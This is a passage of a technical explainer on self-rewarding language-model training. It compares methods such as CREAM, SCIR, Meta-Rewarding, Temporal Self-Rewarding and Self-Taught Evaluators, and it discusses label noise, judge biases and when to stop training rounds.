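The "Yes" method depends on wording too. Garg and colleagues wrote a separate question for each category, such as whether code is correct and functional. When they assigned the questions at random, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's average accuracy fell from 77.7% to 58.4%, and its accuracy on mathematics fell from 56.2% to 21.5%. This method produces almost no ties, so the mathematics result means that, with the wrong question, the model rated the worse solution higher most of the time.

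Accuracy is likely to be lower in practice than the table suggests, for two reasons. Garg and colleagues chose their questions by testing candidates on a sample of RewardBench itself, and some of the scores are much lower on a second benchmark, RM-Bench. Mistral-7B-Instruct ordered 96.2% of RewardBench's mathematics pairs correctly but only 52.1% of RM-Bench's, which is hardly better than chance. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the figures were 98.2% and 48.5%. These models were probably responding to some superficial difference between right and wrong solutions in RewardBench rather than checking the mathematics.

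Even so, the labels were useful for training. Garg and colleagues had Mistral-7B-Instruct write four responses to each of 4,000 prompts, paired the responses with the highest and lowest probability of "Yes", and ran one round of DPO. The model's average on five benchmarks rose from 50.8 to 54.4. It reached 53.1 with labels from a separate reward model and fell to 48.0 with labels from written scores. They ran each experiment once, on 500 questions per benchmark, so the gap between 54.4 and 53.1 could easily be due to chance. Most of the gain came from AlpacaEval, where a model judge compares the answers.

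### What wrong labels do to DPO

Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the labels is right and that the model has no way to tell which ones are wrong. If training gives each pair a margin $m$ in the direction of the better response, the average loss is

$$L(m) = -p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$$

The slope of this function is $\sigma(m) - p$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(m) = p$, which gives

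$$m^* = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The final model in Yuan and colleagues' main experiment agreed with human rankings on 81.7% of pairs. If its labels were that accurate, the ideal margin would be about 1.50. At 65% accuracy, roughly the SFT baseline's level, it would be 0.62. With $\beta = 0.1$, those margins correspond to shifts of 15 and 6.2 nats in the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities. At 50% accuracy, the labels contain no information and the ideal margin is zero.

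Nothing in ordinary DPO makes training stop at the ideal margin. The formula assumes a mixture of right and wrong labels for the same comparison, but each pair has only one label. The loss on that pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the margin in favour of the response labelled as better, and it keeps falling however large $m$ becomes. A large model can fit each pair separately, including the mislabelled ones. Raising $\beta$ doesn't prevent this, because it only changes how far the probabilities must move to produce a given margin.

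The table below shows how much overshooting increases the loss. It gives the average loss against correct labels for a model that favours the response preferred by the training label in every pair, always by the same margin.

| Accuracy of the labels | No training | Ideal margin | Margin of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81.7% | 0.693 | 0.476 | 0.598 |
| 65% | 0.693 | 0.647 | 1.099 |

A margin of 3 gives less than half of the possible improvement with the better labels, and with the worse labels it leaves the model further from the correct preferences than it was before training.

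Real training runs are usually less extreme. Developers make only a few passes over the data, and training on one pair affects similar pairs. As a result, random errors partly cancel, but errors with a common cause, such as a judge's bias towards long answers, do not.

One remedy is label smoothing, which gives every pair a small weight in the opposite direction:

$$L_c(m) = -c\log\sigma(m) - (1-c)\log\sigma(-m)$$

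Even for a single pair, this loss has a minimum at a finite margin, $\ln\big(c/(1-c)\big)$. The ideal value of $c$ is the accuracy of the labels, which a developer without human labels doesn't know.

### Discounting rankings that change between rounds

CREAM (Consistency Regularized Self-Rewarding Language Model) estimates $c$ from the model's consistency. Wang and colleagues reason that if two responses are about equally good, small changes in the model will often reverse their ranking. They therefore rank the same responses by implicit reward under the current model and the previous round's model, and measure how well the two rankings match.

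The measure is Kendall's tau, which for one prompt is the share of response pairs that both models put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Wang and colleagues rescale it to run from 0 to 1 and average it over all prompts:

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\tau_j + 1}{2}$$

Without ties, $C$ is the average across prompts of the share of response pairs that the two models rank in the same order. Suppose one model ranks five responses A, B, C, D, E and the other ranks them B, A, C, E, D. They disagree on two of the ten pairs, so $\tau_j$ is 0.6 and the prompt contributes 0.8. The highest- and lowest-ranked responses form the preference pair, and $C$ replaces $c$ in the smoothed loss. A $C$ of 0.8 would give every preference pair a target margin of 1.39.

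CREAM's algorithm applies one average to the whole dataset, so a pair on which the two models disagree counts as much as one on which they agree. The method can therefore reduce the model's confidence in a noisy batch of labels, but it doesn't identify the bad ones. Wang and colleagues nonetheless describe it as focusing on the pairs that the two models rank consistently.

They tested it on Llama 3 and Llama 2 models with about 7 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on about 3,400 examples from Open Assistant, the models wrote five responses to each new prompt. Many of the prompts came from the training sets of the five benchmarks the team later tested on. The ordinary self-rewarding runs also took their labels from the implicit reward, so the comparison isolates the effect of the smoothing. The results for Llama 3 were as follows.

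| Self-rewarding rounds | Ordinary: GSM8K | CREAM: GSM8K | Ordinary: average of five | CREAM: average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% | 78.4% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| 1 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% | 81.7% |
| 2 | 77.5% | 81.7% | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| 3 | 75.8% | 82.3% | 79.3% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 64.2% | 81.7% | 75.6% | 83.1% |
| 5 | 59.3% | 82.5% | 68.6% | 82.7% |

After two rounds, the gap between ordinary self-rewarding and CREAM on GSM8K is 4.2 points, which is probably too large to be explained by the choice of questions. By the fifth round, ordinary self-rewarding has made performance much worse, while CREAM has not. On Llama 2, two rounds of ordinary self-rewarding reduced the average score from 49.4% to 40.1%, while CREAM raised it slightly, to 50.5%.

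Some of this may come from smoothing of any kind rather than from measuring consistency. Wang and colleagues also tried constant values of $c$ and reported the best. On Llama 2, the constant reached 50.0% after two rounds, almost as good as CREAM. On Llama 3, it reached 81.3%, closing about a fifth of the gap between ordinary self-rewarding and CREAM, so the measured value seems to have helped there.

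A run with better labels supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues replaced the self-labels with labels from an external reward model, supplemented by the benchmarks' answer keys, and trained without smoothing. Llama 3's GSM8K score rose to 80.8% in the first round, then fell to 76.0% in the second. The score fell even with better labels, so smoothing may protect against more than wrong labels. For Llama 2, however, the external labels raised the average to 59.4%, far above any result with self-labels. Smoothing limited the damage from that model's poor judgement but could not replace good labels.

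The values of $C$ are puzzling. Wang and colleagues give two figures for the consistency between the first two models, 0.73 and 0.39. A value of 0.39 would make the target margin negative, so training would push the model towards the responses it had ranked lower. In the next comparison $C$ was 0.92, which sets a target margin of 2.44. Yet they found that the model's rankings were right at most 70% of the time, and the ideal margin for labels that are right 70% of the time is 0.85.

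### Requiring two readings to agree

In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) compare a model's written judgements with the same version's implicit rewards, whereas consistency between rounds compares two versions of a model. They ran three rounds of ordinary self-rewarding on Mistral-7B and found that the two disagreed on 49.5% to 52.5% of new pairs.

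This is what you would expect if at least one of them was no better than chance. If the two readings are right with probabilities $a$ and $b$ and make independent errors, they disagree with probability $a(1-b) + b(1-a)$. If both are right 70% of the time, they disagree 42% of the time. If either is right 50% of the time, they disagree 50% of the time, however accurate the other is. The written judgements were more likely to be the ones at chance, since their accuracy on RewardBench was only about 50% even after Zhou and colleagues excluded ties.

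Their method, Self-Consistent Internal Rewards (SCIR), replaces written scores with pairwise verdicts, which it reads from the probability of a single token. Two judging prompts, each with the responses in both orders, give four verdicts to average. At every training step the method does two things:

- If one reading is more than 70% confident about a pair, a consistency loss pulls the other towards it. An extra term rewards confidence, because otherwise the two could agree by both settling at 50%.
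- The pair contributes to the DPO loss only if both readings prefer the same response.

Zhou and colleagues started from Mistral-7B with basic fine-tuning and used 4,000 prompts in each of three rounds. The figures below are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Source of labels | Before | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Written scores | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Implicit reward | 10.7% | 14.2% |
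| Separate reward model | 10.2% | 15.9% |
| SCIR | 10.8% | 24.9% |

SCIR's plain win rate rose from 6.0% to 23.9%, and its answers doubled in length. Its GSM8K score did not improve, going from 36.6% to 36.5%. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, a stronger starting point, SCIR raised the length-controlled win rate from 22.1% to 35.0%. Ordinary self-rewarding raised that model's plain win rate by 12 points, but its length-controlled rate by only half a point.

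Agreement between readings accounts for only part of the gain. SCIR also relabels the pairs throughout training, penalises long responses in later rounds and adjusts the reference model. Zhou and colleagues repeated the third round without parts of the method. The full version went from 18.5% to 24.9%, but reached only 22.7% without the consistency loss and 22.4% without the filter on DPO pairs. They did not run this comparison for the first two rounds.

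The weakness of written scores is better established. Zhou and colleagues, Garg and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all found that models of around 7 billion parameters produced worse training labels when they wrote scores than when they used another method. Yuan and colleagues' original procedure may have worked partly because their model was ten times as large.

### Can consistency detect a stable error?

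Consistency checks can detect judgements that vary, but not ones that are consistently wrong. If a model always rates a confident answer above a correct but hesitant one, it will do so in either answer order, with both prompts and in successive rounds. CREAM would give its labels a high weight, and SCIR would keep the pair.

Agreement between the two readings is informative only to the extent that their errors differ. Suppose each reading is correct on 70% of pairs. If their errors are independent, they agree on 58% of pairs, and about 84% of those shared labels are correct. If their errors are identical, they agree on every pair, but only 70% of the labels are correct. A developer who sees only the agreement rate would think the second case is better.

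Both methods risk moving towards the second case. In CREAM, the current model has just trained on labels from the model that checks its rankings, so the two models will share many errors. SCIR's two readings start out more independent, but the consistency loss trains them to agree, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are right. Zhou and colleagues checked SCIR's judgements against outside labels from RewardBench. The judgements on which both readings agreed were more accurate than either reading alone, and for Mistral-7B-Instruct their accuracy rose over the rounds. This suggests that the two readings were not just converging on shared mistakes, at least on RewardBench's pairs. A developer would still need to check the model's judgements of its own responses against people's judgements.

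### Does a model favour its own answers?

Self-preference bias, a model's tendency to favour its own responses, is a stable and fairly well-studied error. Its effect is limited in a standard self-rewarding round because the model wrote every candidate, so a general bias towards its own work doesn't favour one candidate over another. It matters more when a developer adds responses from people or other models. It could also matter within a standard round if it comes from a bias towards a certain style, because some of the model's responses will have more of that style than others.

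The simplest measure is how often a judge prefers its own answers to another model's. But a strong model should often prefer its own answers, because they are often better. Chen and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the rate at which a panel of three other models prefers the same answers:

$$\text{DBG} = w_{\text{judge}} - w_{\text{panel}}$$

For example, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3% of the time. The panel preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen, if anything, underrated its own answers. A comparison with Llama's judgements alone might have suggested that Qwen was biased towards its own answers, because Llama preferred them only 50.0% of the time. Chen and colleagues checked the panel against human annotators on 100 pairs, and the two agreed on 74.

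Measured bias was much higher in small models. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct scored 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version. However, a model that judges poorly can also score high without favouring its own answers. The small model's answers were compared with those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which were presumably far better. If the panel preferred the small model's answers 8% of the time and the small model guessed at random, it would choose its own 50% of the time and score 42 points.

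Style seems to explain part of the bias. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both sets of answers in the same style, the bias score of the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2.

Yang and colleagues deal with quality differently, by comparing only answers that are about equally good. Two strong models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers of 20 other models to 100 prompts, and a pair counted as equal if the average scores were within 0.25 points out of 10. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones, in both orders. The bias is

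$$\text{bias} = \rho_{\text{self}} - \rho_{\text{other}}$$

where $\rho_{\text{self}}$ is the share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer both times. For $\rho_{\text{other}}$, the judge compares the answers of two other models, one of which serves as the target, and the figure is the share in which it picks the target both times.

The direction of the bias varied between models. Eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of other models and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. Yang and colleagues also tested whether each model could recognise the better answer when the gap was at least 2.5 points. Thirteen models did so at least 80% of the time, but they were often biased too: six favoured their own answers, five favoured those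 of other models and two were neutral.

The baseline corrects only for the judge's indecision, although Yang and colleagues intend it to cancel out general tastes, such as a preference for long answers. Because the choice of target is arbitrary, $\rho_{\text{other}}$ should be about half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders, whatever its tastes are. A model that prefers bullet points and also writes them will therefore still appear to favour itself. The results also depend on the two scoring models. If they underrate a model's answers, that model will look biased when it correctly prefers them.

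Attempts to remove the bias have had mixed results. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, used a panel of other models to separate justified from unjustified self-preference in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's judgements of news summaries. They then added a fixed vector to the model's activations to steer it away from its own summaries. The best vectors reversed 97% of the unjustified choices, but the most common type also reversed around 90% of the justified ones, so it mostly made the model choose against its own summaries whether or not they were better.

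Yang and colleagues changed only the prompt, asking the judge to pick the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority. In four models that favoured their own answers, this reduced the bias by an average of 31.5%, with little effect on how well they identified clearly better answers. Just asking the judge to explain its reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

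## Keeping later training rounds informative

Gains tend to shrink over repeated self-rewarding rounds, and some runs end with a worse model than they started with. Part of the slowdown is unavoidable, because the generation-verification gap shrinks as the model learns what it can from its own judgements. The rest comes from changes in the training data.

Responses grow longer if the judge favours length, which may have happened in the original self-rewarding experiment. As answers improve, the judge also gives more of them the top score, and tied responses produce no pair. Finally, chosen and rejected responses become alike because the same model writes both. Its worst answers improve along with its best ones, so each pair has less contrast to learn from. Meta-Rewarding tries to limit length and improve the judging, while Temporal Self-Rewarding tries to restore the contrast.

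### Comparing judgements as well as responses

In ordinary self-rewarding, a model gets no training in judging beyond the seed data. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) argue that this is a major reason why gains fade. Their model writes responses and scores them as a judge, then acts as a meta-judge by comparing its own judgements. DPO trains the model on the resulting preference pairs of judgements as well as the usual pairs of responses.

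They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and fine-tuned it on the judging examples from Yuan and colleagues' seed data. They then ran four rounds, each with 5,000 new prompts that Llama 2-Chat 70B generated. For every prompt, the model wrote seven responses and judged each one eleven times, using the original five-point grading instructions. Each round therefore required about 35,000 responses and 385,000 judgements. In early tests, averaging more than eleven scores brought the model no closer to human rankings.

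To train the judge, Wu and colleagues picked the response to each prompt whose eleven scores varied most, because the model was least certain about it. The meta-judge receives the prompt, the response, the grading instructions and two judgements, such as one that gives the response 5 for being thorough and another that gives it 3 because it never answers the question. It explains which judgement is more accurate and names a winner. The eleven judgements make 55 pairs, and the meta-judge compares each pair in both orders.

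Judgement $m$ earns credit against judgement $n$ according to

$$B_{mn} = \omega_1\,[m \text{ wins when shown first}] + \omega_2\,[m \text{ wins when shown second}]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The weights correct for position bias. If the meta-judge picks the first judgement in 60% of all comparisons, $\omega_1$ is 0.4 and $\omega_2$ is 0.6, so a win from the less favoured position counts for more. A judgement that wins in both orders earns 1 and its opponent earns nothing. If the meta-judge picks whichever judgement comes first, both earn 0.4 and the comparison favours neither.

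Wu and colleagues then give each judgement a rating $\varepsilon$ by maximising

$$\sum_{m,n} B_{mn} \log \sigma(\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, applied to judgements instead of responses. The judgements with the highest and lowest ratings form the preference pair. The meta-judge also favoured long judgements, so Wu and colleagues discarded pairs in which the chosen judgement exceeded 1,100 characters in the first round or 1,000 in the second. The third and fourth rounds used only pairs of responses.

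### A length rule for choosing pairs

Instead of always pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, Wu and colleagues treat responses with similar scores as equally good and use length to choose between them. If the scores for a prompt run from $S_{\min}$ to $S_{\max}$, a parameter $\rho$ defines a top tier and a bottom tier:

$$\text{top: } s \ge S_{\max} - \rho\,(S_{\max} - S_{\min}), \qquad \text{bottom: } s \le S_{\min} + \rho\,(S_{\max} - S_{\min})$$

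The shortest response in the top tier becomes the chosen one, and the longest in the bottom tier becomes the rejected one. Here is an invented example with $\rho = 0.4$.

| Response | Average score | Characters | Tier | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.8 | 2,600 | Top | None |
| B | 4.6 | 2,100 | Top | None |
| C | 4.3 | 1,500 | Top | Chosen |
| D | 4.0 | 1,900 | Neither | None |
| E | 3.8 | 2,400 | Bottom | Rejected |
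| F | 3.5 | 1,200 | Bottom | None |
| G | 3.3 | 900 | Bottom | None |

The scores span 1.5 points, so each tier is 0.6 points wide. The top tier starts at 4.2 and the bottom tier ends at 3.9. Pairing by score alone would have matched A with G and trained the model towards a response 1,700 characters longer than the rejected one. With the length rule, the chosen response is 900 characters shorter than the rejected one.

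The correction reduces the difference in score between the two responses from 1.5 points to 0.5, so a noisy judge is more likely to have put them in the wrong order. In general, the rule guarantees a difference of only $1 - 2\rho$ times the range of scores, which is a fifth of the range when $\rho$ is 0.4. The tiers meet when $\rho$ is 0.5, and above that a single response can belong to both.

Wu and colleagues tested the rule by repeating the fourth round of a self-rewarding run that had no meta-judge. The win rates are from AlpacaEval 2.

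| Fourth round | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Mean characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\rho = 0$ | 34.7% | 36.1% | 2,063 |
| $\rho = 0.1$ | 35.5% | 35.4% | 2,005 |
| $\rho = 0.3$ | 35.8% | 32.0% | 1,806 |
| Discard chosen responses over 2,500 characters | 32.9% | 33.3% | 1,982 |

A higher $\rho$ shortened the answers and lowered the plain win rate, while the length-controlled win rate rose by about a point. A change that small could easily be chance on 805 prompts, so the clear effect is on length. Discarding long responses outright gave the lowest length-controlled rate and shortened the answers less than $\rho = 0.3$ did.

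The model with a meta-judge needed a stronger setting. In the first round, Wu and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0 and discarded pairs whose chosen response was over 2,500 characters. They used 0.32 in the second and third rounds and 0.4 in the fourth, where answers averaged 2,003 characters, compared with 2,212 at $\rho = 0$.

### What the meta-judge added

The comparison below is with a self-rewarding run that had the same starting model and a version of the length rule, but no meta-judge.

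| Stage | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: self-rewarding | Meta-Rewarding | Arena-Hard: self-rewarding | Meta-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% | 22.9% | 20.6% | 20.6% |
| After judging examples | 25.5% | 25.5% | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| Round 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 23.2% | 25.1% |
| Round 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 26.3% | 27.4% |
| Round 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| Round 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 27.3% | 29.1% |

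The length-controlled win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4% while the mean answer length grew by only about 5%, so length explains little of the improvement. Performance improved in 17 of 18 categories of AlpacaEval prompts, though only slightly in mathematics and travel.

Most of the gain does not depend on the meta-judge. Of the 16.5 points, fine-tuning on the judging examples accounts for 2.6, ordinary self-rewarding for another 10.0 and the meta-judge for the last 4.0. The 2.6 may be too high, because the starting model scored 24.6% when Wu and colleagues tested it themselves.

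The 4-point advantage is also uncertain. After three rounds it was only 0.6 points, and the self-rewarding model was slightly ahead on Arena-Hard. The final Arena-Hard scores differ by 1.8 points, and each has a margin of error of about 2. The two runs also used different length settings and different rules of thumb for choosing checkpoints. The self-rewarding run kept $\rho$ at 0 for three rounds, then used 0.1. Retuning its fourth round raised the score to at most 35.8%, so the setting in that round does not explain the difference, but the earlier settings might.

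Replacing the model's own labels with those of Starling-RM-34B, a much larger separate reward model, did not help. After one round, the length-controlled win rate was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% for Meta-Rewarding. Wu and colleagues suspect that the reward model favoured long answers.

### How the meta-judge failed

In the first round, when two judgements gave different scores, the meta-judge chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time. This rose to 98% in the second round. By then its verdicts contained almost no information beyond the scores, so training on them mainly taught the judge to give higher scores. The judge's average score for responses from the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5, even though that model had not changed.

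When scores cluster near the maximum, differences between responses are harder to detect. The judge gave scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although the instructions call for whole points. This helped to separate good responses, but it was an unintended result of training, so a developer could not rely on it.

Position bias also grew on Wu and colleagues' measure, from 44% to 68% overall and from 48% to 88% for judgements with equal scores. The credit formula cancels verdicts that depend only on position, so the bias wastes comparisons more often than it reverses them. But when most comparisons cancel, the ratings depend on the few that remain. Wu and colleagues say that position bias limited further improvement in the third round.

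They tested the judges in two ways. The first measured each judge's agreement with human rankings of Open Assistant responses. In the second, each judge picked the best and worst of seven responses from the original Llama model, and GPT-4 compared the two, with ties counting as half.

| Stage | Human rankings: self-rewarding | Meta-Rewarding | GPT-4: self-rewarding | Meta-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
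| After judging examples | 63.2% | 63.2% | 61.7% | 61.7% |
| Round 1 | 63.0% | 57.7% | 55.2% | 60.1% |
| Round 2 | 64.1% | 66.6% | 54.9% | 61.6% |
| Round 3 | 60.2% | 63.4% | 61.1% | 63.4% |
| Round 4 | 61.5% | 63.0% | 64.4% | 64.5% |

The judge's agreement with people peaked after the second round, the last with judge training, and had returned to its starting level by the fourth. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model's own responses had become too different from the human-written ones in the test. Agreement with GPT-4 kept rising, but the self-rewarding judge reached the same level without any judge training. The meta-judge therefore did not lead to a lasting improvement in the judge. It may still have improved the answers, because the judge was more accurate in the middle rounds, when it was labelling data for the later ones.

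### Why similar responses weaken the DPO gradient

Even an accurate judge helps little if the responses hardly differ. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding on Llama-3.1-8B and had GPT-4o-mini score the pairs. The average score difference between chosen and rejected responses shrank to about a ninth of its original size. The model's internal representations of the two responses also became more similar.

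To see why this matters, write $g(y)$ for $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the direction in parameter space that makes response $y$ more probable. The DPO gradient for one pair is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(g(y_w) - g(y_l)\big)$$

where $m$ is the margin. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ never exceeds 1, so if the difference in brackets is tiny, the whole gradient is tiny. Let $h_w$ and $h_l$ be the representations of the two responses. If $g$ changes smoothly with the representation, the mean value theorem gives

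$$\lVert g(y_w) - g(y_l) \rVert \le C\,\lVert h_w - h_l \rVert$$

where $C$ is the fastest rate at which $g$ changes on the line between the two representations. As the representations converge, the right-hand side goes to zero, and so does the gradient.

In a model with two parameters, if $g(y_w)$ is (4, 3) and $g(y_l)$ is (1, −2), the difference is (3, 5), with a length of about 5.8. If the rejected response is instead a close paraphrase with a gradient of (3.8, 3.1), the difference is (0.2, −0.1), with a length of about 0.22. Each response still has a large gradient, but the two nearly cancel. If two responses begin with the same 50 tokens, the gradients from those tokens cancel exactly and contribute nothing to the update.

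The proof has limited generality because it treats text as continuous and assumes that training does not alter how text maps to representations. It therefore explains the problem better than it predicts its size. Small gradients also do not stop training, because optimisers such as Adam, which most language-model training uses, rescale them. The greater danger may be that label noise dominates the training signal. When two responses are almost equally good, the judge often labels the worse one as better, and this can happen even when they are worded quite differently and the gradient is large.

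### Rejected responses from the past, chosen ones from the future

Temporal Self-Rewarding restores the contrast by taking responses from different stages of training. Each round has four steps:

1. The current model and the initial fine-tuned model each write seven responses to every prompt, and the current model scores all fourteen.
2. The current model's best response becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring of the fourteen becomes the rejected one. DPO on these pairs turns a copy of the current model into a temporary "future" model.
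3. The future model writes seven more responses, which the current model scores. If the best of these scores higher than the chosen response, it replaces it.
4. DPO on the updated pairs trains the current model, and the future model has no further use.

Suppose the current model's responses score between 4.1 and 4.7, the initial model's worst response scores 2.9, and the future model's best scores 4.9. Ordinary self-rewarding would produce a pair 0.6 points apart. Using the initial model's worst response as the rejected one widens the difference to 1.8 points, and also using the future model's best as the chosen one widens it to 2.0. In the first round the current and initial models are identical, so the initial model's responses only add seven more samples to choose from.

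Wang, Wang and colleagues' method uses two DPO runs per round, so they compared two rounds of it with four of ordinary self-rewarding. They also tested a version with old rejected responses but no future model. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-rewarding | 8.7% | 6.0% |
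| Self-rewarding, four rounds | 19.9% | 19.7% |
| Old rejected responses only, four rounds | 25.7% | 29.1% |
| Full method, two rounds | 27.9% | 29.4% |

The full method's plain win rate of 29.4% is nearly 10 points above ordinary self-rewarding's 19.7%. With length control, the advantage is 8 points. Most of this advantage comes from the old rejected responses, and the temporary future model adds about 2 points. A developer who wants a simpler procedure could therefore keep the initial model's responses, as SynPO does, and skip the future model.

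The advantage varied between models. With Qwen2.5-7B, the length-controlled win rate was 34.0%, compared with 21.5% for ordinary self-rewarding. With Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 38.7% and 35.6%. That model was still improving in its fourth round of ordinary self-rewarding, so there may have been less of a problem to fix. With Llama-3.2-3B, the plain win rate more than doubled, from 3.4% to 8.2%, but the length-controlled rates were almost identical.

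The result for the smallest model suggests a weakness in the method. If the current model writes longer answers than the initial model did, the old rejected responses will usually be shorter than the chosen ones, and training on these pairs will favour longer answers. Llama-3.1-8B's answers grew from 1,324 characters to 2,063 with the full method, and to 1,882 with ordinary self-rewarding. Wang, Wang and colleagues did not combine their method with Wu and colleagues' length rule, which might correct this. Old responses also contain mistakes that the current model may have stopped making, and learning to avoid those is of little use.

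The method also relies on outside judgement. GPT-4o scored the responses in the seed judging data, and Wang, Wang and colleagues kept the 1,871 examples in which GPT-4o's ranking matched the dataset's. The model therefore learnt to judge partly from GPT-4o, which also judged the final answers.

For developers with real users, *DRIFT* (2025) proposes using responses that left users dissatisfied as the rejected responses and fresh responses from the current model as the chosen ones. The rejected responses keep the contrast within each pair wide, and they reflect faults that people noticed.

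### Training a judge on answers with a known order

The meta-judge failed because the model both made the judgements and evaluated them. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *Self-Taught Evaluators* by constructing pairs in which one response should be worse, so they can check each judgement without human labels.

"Self-Taught Evaluators" took 20,582 reasoning prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. A separate model, Mixtral, answered each prompt, then wrote a related but different prompt and answered that too. The second answer served as the bad answer to the original prompt. For example, if the original prompt asks how to get red wine out of a wool carpet, the altered one might ask about a cotton shirt. Advice to put the shirt in a hot wash is a good answer to the altered prompt but a bad answer to the original. Asking the model directly for a bad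 answer also worked, but the judge trained on those answers was less accurate.

The judge then compares the two answers up to 15 times, writing out its reasoning each time. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues keep one randomly chosen judgement that reaches the right verdict, and discard the pair if none does. Mixtral writes the judgements for the first round. They fine-tune Llama-3-70B-Instruct on the surviving judgements, then use the resulting judge to produce judgements for the next round. Each round starts again from the original Llama model, so errors can accumulate in the data but not in the weights.

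| Judge | RewardBench | Agreement with people on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 75.4% | 77.8% |
| Round 1 | 83.9% | 79.0% |
| Round 2 | 86.0% | 78.7% |
| Round 3 | 87.5% | 78.9% |
| Round 4 | 87.7% | 77.5% |
| Round 5 | 88.3% | 78.9% |

On RewardBench, a judge trained by the same procedure on human-labelled pairs reached 87.0%, and the final judge scored higher. But its agreement with people on MT-Bench rose by only about a point. The largest gain on RewardBench was in the difficult chat category, where accuracy rose from 58.9% to 84.2%. Many pairs in that category come from a benchmark that, like the judge's training data, includes wrong answers made by answering a similar prompt, so the judge may mostly have learnt to spot answers to the wrong prompt. On HelpSteer2, a set of human-rated responses, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.0%, which suggests that some of the improvement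 was more general.

*J1* (2025) describes a later method that uses reinforcement learning to train judges on synthetic pairs. It includes every pair in both orders and rewards the judge for reaching the same verdict each time, which targets the position bias that affected Meta-Rewarding.

Neither method by itself shows that a better judge keeps self-rewarding rounds useful, because the purpose of both is to train judges. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, provide more direct evidence. In their system, one copy of a model writes difficult tasks, another copy learns to answer them by reinforcement learning, and a separate reward model scores the answers. They retrain the reward model every round on two kinds of pair:

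- the answering copy's response, preferred to an attempt by the task-writing copy, which has had no training in answering
- a response that combines solutions to smaller subtasks, preferred to the answering copy's single attempt

They used Qwen3-4B-Base to compare this with a run in which the reward model stayed frozen. The two runs were close for three rounds, but then the frozen run levelled off while the other kept improving through the tenth. At the end, the frozen run was 1.7 points behind on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points behind on open-ended ones. This fits Wu and colleagues' argument that judging has to improve along with answering.

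The labels were not always right. Claude Opus 4.8 initially agreed with 87.9% of the labels on the first kind of pair, but agreement fell to about 66% as the tasks became harder. On the second kind, agreement rose from 21.1% to between 70 and 80% in later rounds. It started low because the model being trained could not yet solve the subtasks reliably. A developer who builds pairs this way should check a sample before trusting the intended order.

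J-Zero also differs from self-rewarding DPO in ways that limit the comparison. Its reward model had already learnt from outside preference data. Its rounds are also short, with only 15 training steps for the answering copy, so its ten rounds do not show that DPO would keep working for ten rounds.

### When to stop

A developer can monitor each cause of fading gains during training. Comparing the lengths of chosen and rejected responses shows whether the labels favour longer responses. The share of prompts that produce a pair shows whether the judge still gives different scores to responses to the same prompt. A fixed outside model can score a sample of pairs from every round to show whether the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses is shrinking. The model's own scores don't work for this because they can drift upwards while quality stays the same.

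These measures help to identify what has gone wrong, but they do not reliably show when to stop training. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked the variance of the rewards, the randomness of the model's outputs and the diversity of its text over 15 rounds of self-training on mathematics. Accuracy peaked in the fourth round and then declined, while all three measures fluctuated without giving a clear warning.

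A more dependable rule is to test each round's model on held-out prompts, stop when the score has not improved for two rounds, and return to the best checkpoint. Stopping at the first dip can miss later gains. In Wang, Wang and colleagues' self-rewarding run with Llama-3.1-70B, the length-controlled win rate fell from 33.5% to 33.1% in the third round, then rose to 35.6% in the fourth.

The choice of score also matters. When the same team used a separate 13-billion-parameter judge to label data for Temporal Self-Rewarding, the second round raised the plain win rate from 31.3% to 35.4% but cut the length-controlled rate from 26.6% to 19.9%. A developer watching only the plain rate would have kept the worse model. Scores for different goals can also peak in different rounds. In *ImProver 2* (2026), a system that learns to rewrite formal proofs, one measure peaked in the second round and two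 others in the third, so the researchers kept a separate checkpoint for each.

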